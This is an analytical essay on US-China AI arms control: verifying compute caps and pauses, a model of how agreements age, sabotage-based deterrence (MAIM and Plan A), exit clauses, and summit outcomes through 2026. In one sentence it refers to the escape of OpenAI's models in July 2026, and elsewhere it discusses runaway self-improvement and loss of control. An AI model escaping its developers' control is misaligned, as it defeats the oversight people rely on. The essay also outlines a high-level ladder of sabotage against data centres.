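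AI researchers are easier to watch than small clusters, since perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They also eventually need a lot of compute, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to do with staff at chemical plants. Governments could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has done by paying informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families too. Interviews and whistleblowers can uncover a secret project that satellites would miss, but finding no evidence of one does not prove that none exists.

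Both methods probably work better in the United States than in China, where speaking out is more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman found a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington pressed for inspections partly because Moscow could already learn a lot from America's open society. The methods will also become less useful as AI takes over research, because a project run mostly by AI systems needs fewer people who could expose it.

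Scher suggests resident auditors for laboratories that declare themselves, along with software that reviews code and reports only violations. The software would protect trade secrets, but both governments would have to be confident that nobody could fool it.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are even harder to control because inspectors who watch one copy being deleted cannot know whether another exists. Monitored chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list, but Scher notes that similar controls on copying music and films have a poor record.

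Military software has both features that Vaynman and Volpe warn about. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an update could remove the need for approval after inspectors had left. To check, inspectors would need access to the code, which could show them how to defeat the weapon.

### Why agreements age

Even a well-designed agreement becomes harder to verify over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable, but their compute stocks keep doubling every six months. If the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap, because it has less to copy as it catches up. The longer the pause has lasted before the follower cheats, the more compute it could use and the less time the leader would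 have to respond.

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive to maintain that chance:

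| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months monitoring may take to find a cheat | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, both countries would rather abandon the agreement and race than keep paying for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries committed to doing the same safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and the limit would rise to 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause.

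The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so only the direction of change deserves much weight. They may also be too optimistic, for two reasons. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the military secrets it might reveal. And although a 32 per cent chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance of escape to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which would use resources worth more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

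The more alike the two countries are, the sooner the follower could catch up. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. Nuclear limits, by contrast, became possible once the superpowers were evenly matched. According to Gan, China's shortage of chips makes a pause easier to verify now than it would be after China had caught up. A cap on chip production would also help, because the time needed to catch up depends mainly on how fast compute grows.

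Better algorithms also make an agreement less effective over time. Parshall estimates that efficiency currently improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 20,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in about eight months, which could put it below the size that satellites reliably detect. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 50 per cent a year, this would take about 20 months. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across many small sites. A compute cap may therefore need a ban on research to remain effective, and such a ban is much harder to verify than the cap.

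### Which rules governments could check

On this evidence, the main types of rule rank as follows, from the easiest to verify to the hardest:

| Rule | How well governments could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute caps | Well for large sites, poorly for small ones | Chips already in circulation |
| Pauses on large training runs | Fairly well in declared data centres | Telling training from permitted uses without exposing secrets |
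| Limits on cyber use | Only after an attack | Proving who was responsible |
| Bans on research | Poorly outside declared laboratories | Experiments that need very few chips |
| Human control of weapons | Very poorly | Software that is easy to change and too secret to inspect |

Limits on cyber use are easier to verify than bans on research because a serious attack has a victim, who will usually notice it. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such limits on what states do, rather than on what they own, for technologies in the dead zone. However, nobody can detect a violation until the damage has happened.

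Rules also differ in how much checking they need. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, an agreement needs no monitoring if cheating brings only a small gain. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches may need almost none, since a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The same promise about drones is weaker, because an army might want to break it as soon as an enemy jammed the drones' radio links. Compute caps are the easiest rule to check, but they need the most checking if a secret training run could decide the contest.

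## Enforcing restraint by threatening sabotage

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival has broken an agreement, but they cannot make the rival stop. In Gan's model of a pause, the honest side's only response is to start racing again. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a harsher response, in which states would sabotage any AI project that might let its owner dominate the others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

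### Steps, ladder and conditions

The argument has four steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could overpower its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would rather risk a conflict than accept either outcome.
3. They can stop the project, because frontier AI depends on large, exposed data centres and poorly guarded laboratories.
4. Every state knows this, so none tries to dominate.

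None of this requires a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a standoff to arise by itself, and they deny that they are urging anyone to attack. They do want governments to make it more orderly, starting with a ladder of responses that each side knows in advance:

| Rung | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Spying | Find out how far the project has got and where it is weak |
| Covert sabotage | Get an insider or hacker to spoil a training run |
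| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

States would also build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, admit inspectors and perhaps share control of off-switches. Each country would in effect have to keep one of its most valuable industries open to attack.

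### Seeing the decisive moment

The main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes it as the most likely route to dominance through AI and a plausible route to losing control of AI.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI advances in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. If AI did 60 per cent of a laboratory's research one year and 70 per cent the next, a rival would struggle to decide which level justified a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threat even though "devastating" has no exact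 threshold.

A vague threshold works better when everyone can see that someone has crossed it, as with a national blackout. Automated research would be harder to notice because it could begin inside a data centre that had been running for years. Satellites can find the building but can't show what its chips are doing, so a rival would need spies or inspectors. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the danger, but a deterrent still fails if the state making the threat cannot tell when to carry it out.

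A state might also discover a rival's recursion too late to sabotage it. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. If recursion took a year, spies could take three months to confirm it and leaders another month to decide, leaving eight months for sabotage. If it took three weeks, there would be no time. In that case, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line, though this would also cover more ordinary research.

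### Protecting and dispersing data centres

Data centres are vulnerable today. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024. An insider could destroy servers, and an attack on the local power or water supply could halt a whole site. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burying data centres would solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, rivals could attack before it was finished, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

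A more serious problem for MAIM, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, is that a developer could move its training to other sites and replace what it had lost. In Gan's example, a country's stock of AI chips doubles every six months, so in that time it receives as many new chips as it had at the start. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the stock, the country could replace the loss in less than six months, provided it had somewhere to put the new chips. Attacking chip factories would do more lasting damage, but many of the most important ones are in Taiwan, so it would risk a much larger war.

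According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security must also be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. No company would choose that level voluntarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if laboratories became very hard to hack, the threat would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

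Hendrycks and Khoja reply that strong defences would take money and time away from research, and that building them would show rivals what a state intended. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might defend itself anyway by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines.

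### Where the nuclear parallel breaks

In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so the threat succeeds if nobody strikes first. Under MAIM, the state trying to preserve the balance of power has to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Nuclear deterrence therefore helps to protect the data centres that must be vulnerable for MAIM to work.

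Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague deterrents work. If the threat works, it could also deter China from sabotaging an American data centre.

Suppose Chinese leaders thought American dominance would be half as bad as nuclear war. Suppose also that bombing the data centres had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. They should bomb only if they thought the project had at least a 40 per cent chance of leading to American dominance. For a cyberattack with the same chance of success and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the threshold would be 4 per cent. Quiet sabotage is therefore much easier to threaten credibly, and past cyberattacks have rarely led to physical force.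 However, none of those attacks targeted a project that a great power thought would decide its future.

Sabotage is also a much weaker penalty than nuclear destruction. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success is 100 points better than giving up, and being sabotaged is 10 points worse, the state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is at least 91 per cent likely to work. If the penalty were nuclear destruction, at 10,000 points worse than giving up, a 1 per cent chance would be enough to deter it.

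Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because sabotage would slow the project and threats against the riskiest methods might push developers towards safer ones. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it gives up the claim that no state would try in the first place.

A common but weaker objection is that threats of sabotage can't deter because sabotage is hard to trace. Nuclear retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Anonymity might make sabotage more likely, since the saboteur would have less to fear, though the victim might then blame the wrong country.

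### Plan A and the destruction of compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines a similar threat with a negotiated deal. Under its "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

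Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the United States and China would enforce the deal. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

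This arrangement fixes some of MAIM's weaknesses. The two governments would have agreed on what counts as cheating, inspectors would be looking for it, and a strike would hit a third country's territory rather than either of their own. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than governments with demands of their own. Friedman also warns that data centres this exposed could tempt a state to seize them, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

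Forethought worries most about what happens if the deal fails. Plan A holds back software while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, even a few days' delay in detecting a violation or deciding to strike could be fatal.

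Forethought doubts most of all that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would be left with the chips they had kept in storage, which the deal would divide in roughly the same proportions as before it. China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having about a tenth as much, so punishing the United States would worsen its own position. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

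China might still do it if its leaders were convinced that runaway AI would kill everyone, but their successors might not be. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but also make a mistake much more dangerous. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent a year, the risk of accidentally destroying much of the economy would be almost 10 per cent over a decade.

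Another option is to freeze compute and let software improve slowly. This would leave less unused capacity for a cheat to exploit, and governments could more easily add chips later than remove them. But new algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and Forethought expects large models that reason in readable words to be safer than small ones that do not. Forethought leans towards starting this way, though it remains sympathetic to Plan A. When AI Futures Project discussed the scenario with readers, one co-author said that Plan S, a much stricter alternative, "might even be better".

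### A support for agreements, not a replacement

The threat of sabotage alone is a poor substitute for regulation because it depends on much of what an agreement would provide. Rivals need a shared idea of the red line, a way to inspect each other's work and a promise not to fortify that work against sabotage. Without these, a government has to guess how close its rival is to success and whether that rival would respond to sabotage with war. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree. They say minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty but more stable forms include verification, and they call its tools "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements.

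Hendrycks and colleagues go too far, however, when they argue that treaties fail without a threat of force behind them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers for years without threatening to bomb any that exceeded the limit. Each knew that the other could start building again. Resuming construction may be too slow a response with AI, because a country that cheated might win before anyone caught up, so an AI agreement probably needs something stronger.

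The "continue" messages look more useful than the bombs. A government could withhold them on strong suspicion and restore them the next day if it was wrong, so the threat is easier to believe. They would also ease Gan's problem of shrinking response times, because switching off a cheat's chips takes far less time than rebuilding a lead. Their technical weakness is that a cheat could secretly disable the switches before breaking the deal, and nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a determined state.

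### How an agreement would end

Governments will be reluctant to accept limits on AI if they do not know how the limits will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. Most of their exit clauses deal with states that want to leave early.

Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. A fixed term is easy to check, but it may expire while AI is still dangerous. Progress in safety research would be a better guide to the danger, but governments and experts would disagree about how much was enough. A period without AI accidents is a poor test, partly because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one on purpose.

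Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider starting to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

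The notice period looks short for an agreement between rivals, since about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer. It is more than half of the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. The five-year term may be too long, since monitoring in Gan's example stops being worthwhile in less than two years. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to speed up.

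Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A threat of sabotage would make withdrawal much harder, because a country could leave lawfully and still be working toward the technology its rivals had promised to destroy. Negotiators would have to decide whether the threat ended with the agreement. Ending it would mean that four months' notice could set off a race, while keeping it would leave the right to withdraw with little meaning, and governments that valued that right might refuse to sign.

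## What governments have agreed on so far

Since 2023, the United States and China have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a series of talks, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to American officials, an understanding about military AI. They have adopted none of the compute caps, inspection schemes or exit clauses that researchers have designed for them. The agreements show that racing states will accept some rules, but not whether they will accept a rule that requires them to give something up.

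### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. One reason may be that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch.

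The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier climate talks. The United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

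The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons changed no American plans, because the 2022 US nuclear posture review already required a human to take part in any such decision. In May 2024, an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same commitment. China did so six months later, which was a small diplomatic success, but Russia has not.

The Lima statement covers only the last step before a nuclear launch. An AI system could still interpret the satellite warning, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks China and the United States should weigh its possible benefits. It recommends looking for red lines both can accept. The Lima statement sets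 one, and negotiators would need others for early warning and for planning strikes.

Asia Society notes that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. More than two years passed without another official dialogue on AI, which Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Little remained of the Geneva talks once they stopped, because their main benefit had been regular contact.

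### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). They signed nothing on the subject (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The talks began on 20 September in New York, with trade officials in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on economic consultations. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Before the talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to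 have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides might at best agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
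| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "AI" |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The U.S. and Chinese texts match closely except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and since September his administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new name, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but in an agreement that sets limits, it could let one government apply a rule to all AI and the other apply it only to systems far beyond human ability.

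Berkowitz also notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would have to tell the other. After an accident like the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, a prompt call from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack, but only if the company had already told the American government. A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents quickly.

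*China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese specialist who thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is unrealistic and recommends narrower projects, including exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, though China's one-page statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Their earlier military channels have a poor record, because either government can refuse to use them in a crisis. China suspended several after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

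### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The published accounts differ so much that it is hard to say what the two leaders agreed about AI.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not a joint decision. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the two countries' relationship. It does not mention military AI, the incident channel or the round of talks due that month.

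The headline phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an NBC interview with Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi both thought such guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The official Chinese account contains nothing like the phrase, so the reports of an agreement on guardrails are based on Trump's description.

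Trump also said that day he opposed strong rules to control superintelligence and would not allow them. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. Favouring minimal rules is consistent with opposing strong ones, but until Trump defines the minimum, nobody can tell which rules he would accept.

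Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, in an interview with CNBC that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. These are very different promises:

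| What the AI does without human involvement | If the promise covers any military decision | If it covers only major actions |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A drone that has lost its radio link picks out and hits a tank | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| A cyber defence system counterattacks a foreign network | Forbidden | Depends on the damage |
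| A command system launches missiles at an airbase | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad version would require real sacrifices. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and fire at missiles automatically. If a sailor had to approve each shot, the gun might fire too late. The broad version would also prohibit the automated counterattacks that worried Taddeo and Floridi. The narrow version would require very little sacrifice, because neither government has an obvious reason to let a machine start a war on its own.

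"Involved" is also unclear. It could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer launches a hundred drones and lets them choose their own targets. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The presidents more likely had the narrow version in mind. One reason to think so is that Bessent told CNBC the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. His government had also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

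Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts and the future of their countries' trade truce. The two leaders could also use it to put the military understanding in writing, and whether they chose "any" or "major" would help show how much each side was willing to give up.

### Summits on military AI

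Governments have tried to set rules for military AI at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The organisers had not invited Russia.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not. Two months later Xi accepted the same nuclear principle in Lima. China therefore agreed with at least part of the blueprint, and may have preferred to make the nuclear promise directly to Washington.

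At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China refused. Reuters quoted the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

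The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It recommends careful testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most armed forces would want these measures anyway, since such a system is a danger to their own side.

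### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The vote was 152 to 4, with the United States in favour, Russia and India against, and China abstaining. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views but did not restrict any weapons.

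A year later, the Assembly voted 159 to 2 to begin a similar exercise on military AI in general, with Russia and North Korea against. In November 2025, however, the United States joined Russia in voting against another resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Both countries also opposed a resolution that year on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, even though the American government had made its own promise on the subject in Lima.

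The most detailed negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members, which include the United States, China and Russia, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons.

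In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" and report to a review conference in November 2026. The mandate did not include writing a treaty, so even if the experts had agreed on everything, governments would still have had to decide whether to negotiate one. The group also works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that all the others support.

The great powers disagree about what a treaty should do. The United States and Russia have argued that the existing laws of war are adequate. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, which include killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban limited to such weapons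 would barely affect China's plans.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process and write one among themselves, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The landmine treaty is widely credited with reducing the use of mines, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would do little to slow a race between them.

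Governments have written one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it excludes national defence. The United States signed it in September 2024. China and Russia have not signed.

### Confidence-building measures

In a November 2026 analysis, Lonergan treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures, meant to prevent misunderstandings rather than limit capabilities. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and that neither has a way to enforce or verify compliance.

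The same questions can be put to the other items:

| Item | What it limits | Is it binding? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | No | No, because command systems are secret |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Nothing | No | Only whether the meetings happen |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Nothing | No | Only whether someone answers, not whether each side reports everything |
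| Planned military crisis memorandum | Nothing known | Unclear | Only through use |
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it | AI acting alone, in any military decision or only in major ones | No | Very poorly, because software is easy to change |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Undefined | No | No |
| REAIM texts and the US declaration | Nothing specific; they recommend good practice | No | No |
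| UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons | Nothing; they call for talks and reports | No | Not applicable |
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Handing responsibility to machines | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Civilian uses that harm rights or democracy | Yes, for states that ratify it | Partly, through reports by members |

The only binding agreement in the table does not cover defence, and none of the agreements on military AI has inspectors. Only the broad version of the Shenzhen understanding would clearly require the United States or China to give up a military capability it now uses.

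Such measures can still help. Lonergan notes that both governments worry about AI contributing to a nuclear crisis, even while they compete to use it in their armed forces. China wrote in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Rivals can reduce that danger without trusting each other much or agreeing on who should lead.

### First steps or free promises

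The hopeful interpretation of this record is that arms control often starts with measures that limit nothing. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. They agreed to give each other at least 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. The notices were voluntary, and states had no right to inspect the exercises.

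The same states strengthened the arrangement in Stockholm in 1986 by lowering the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubling the notice period to 42 days and giving one another the right to inspect. American inspectors visited a Soviet exercise in August 1987, a few months before the INF Treaty opened missile bases to inspection as well. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing sees similar promise in the September agreements. Wang told the Associated Press that contact between officials and between armed forces could help the relationship stay stable for longer.

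The Cold War case also shows how slow this route can be. Inspections came 11 years after Helsinki, and only once Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, had come to power. On the same schedule, the US-China talks that began in Geneva in 2024 would lead to inspections in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives five years before that unless a deal delays it. The talks have already lapsed once, after a single meeting.

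A more sceptical interpretation is that great powers accept only rules that require no sacrifice. Much of the record fits this. The United States promised human control over nuclear weapons when that was already its policy, China offered to ban weapons that few armies would want, and both refused to sign in A Coruña. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes officials discussing guardrails in September while Trump rejected them in public. That is easier to do when the guardrails are weak.

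But the pressure to race does not explain every refusal. The United States supported the texts of 2023 and 2024 while already restricting chip exports to keep ahead of China, then voted against similar texts after Trump returned to office. The change of government explains that reversal better than any change in the race. A later administration could reverse the policy again, so American refusals and promises may not last.

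Undemanding agreements are also weak evidence of whether stricter ones are possible. Two states would sign a promise that left them free to race whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. To tell which situation they are in, someone would have to propose a rule that required a modest but real sacrifice and see who refused it. So far, the sceptical interpretation fits the record better, but largely because the two governments have hardly discussed such a rule in public.

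An AI version of the Helsinki notices would be a reasonable option. Each government would tell the other in advance about training runs above a certain size, without limiting them or revealing how they worked. The notices would reveal something about the pace of each country's laboratories, and American companies in particular might object. But satellites can already find the largest data centres, so the notices would reveal less than they might seem to, and each side could partly check the other's.
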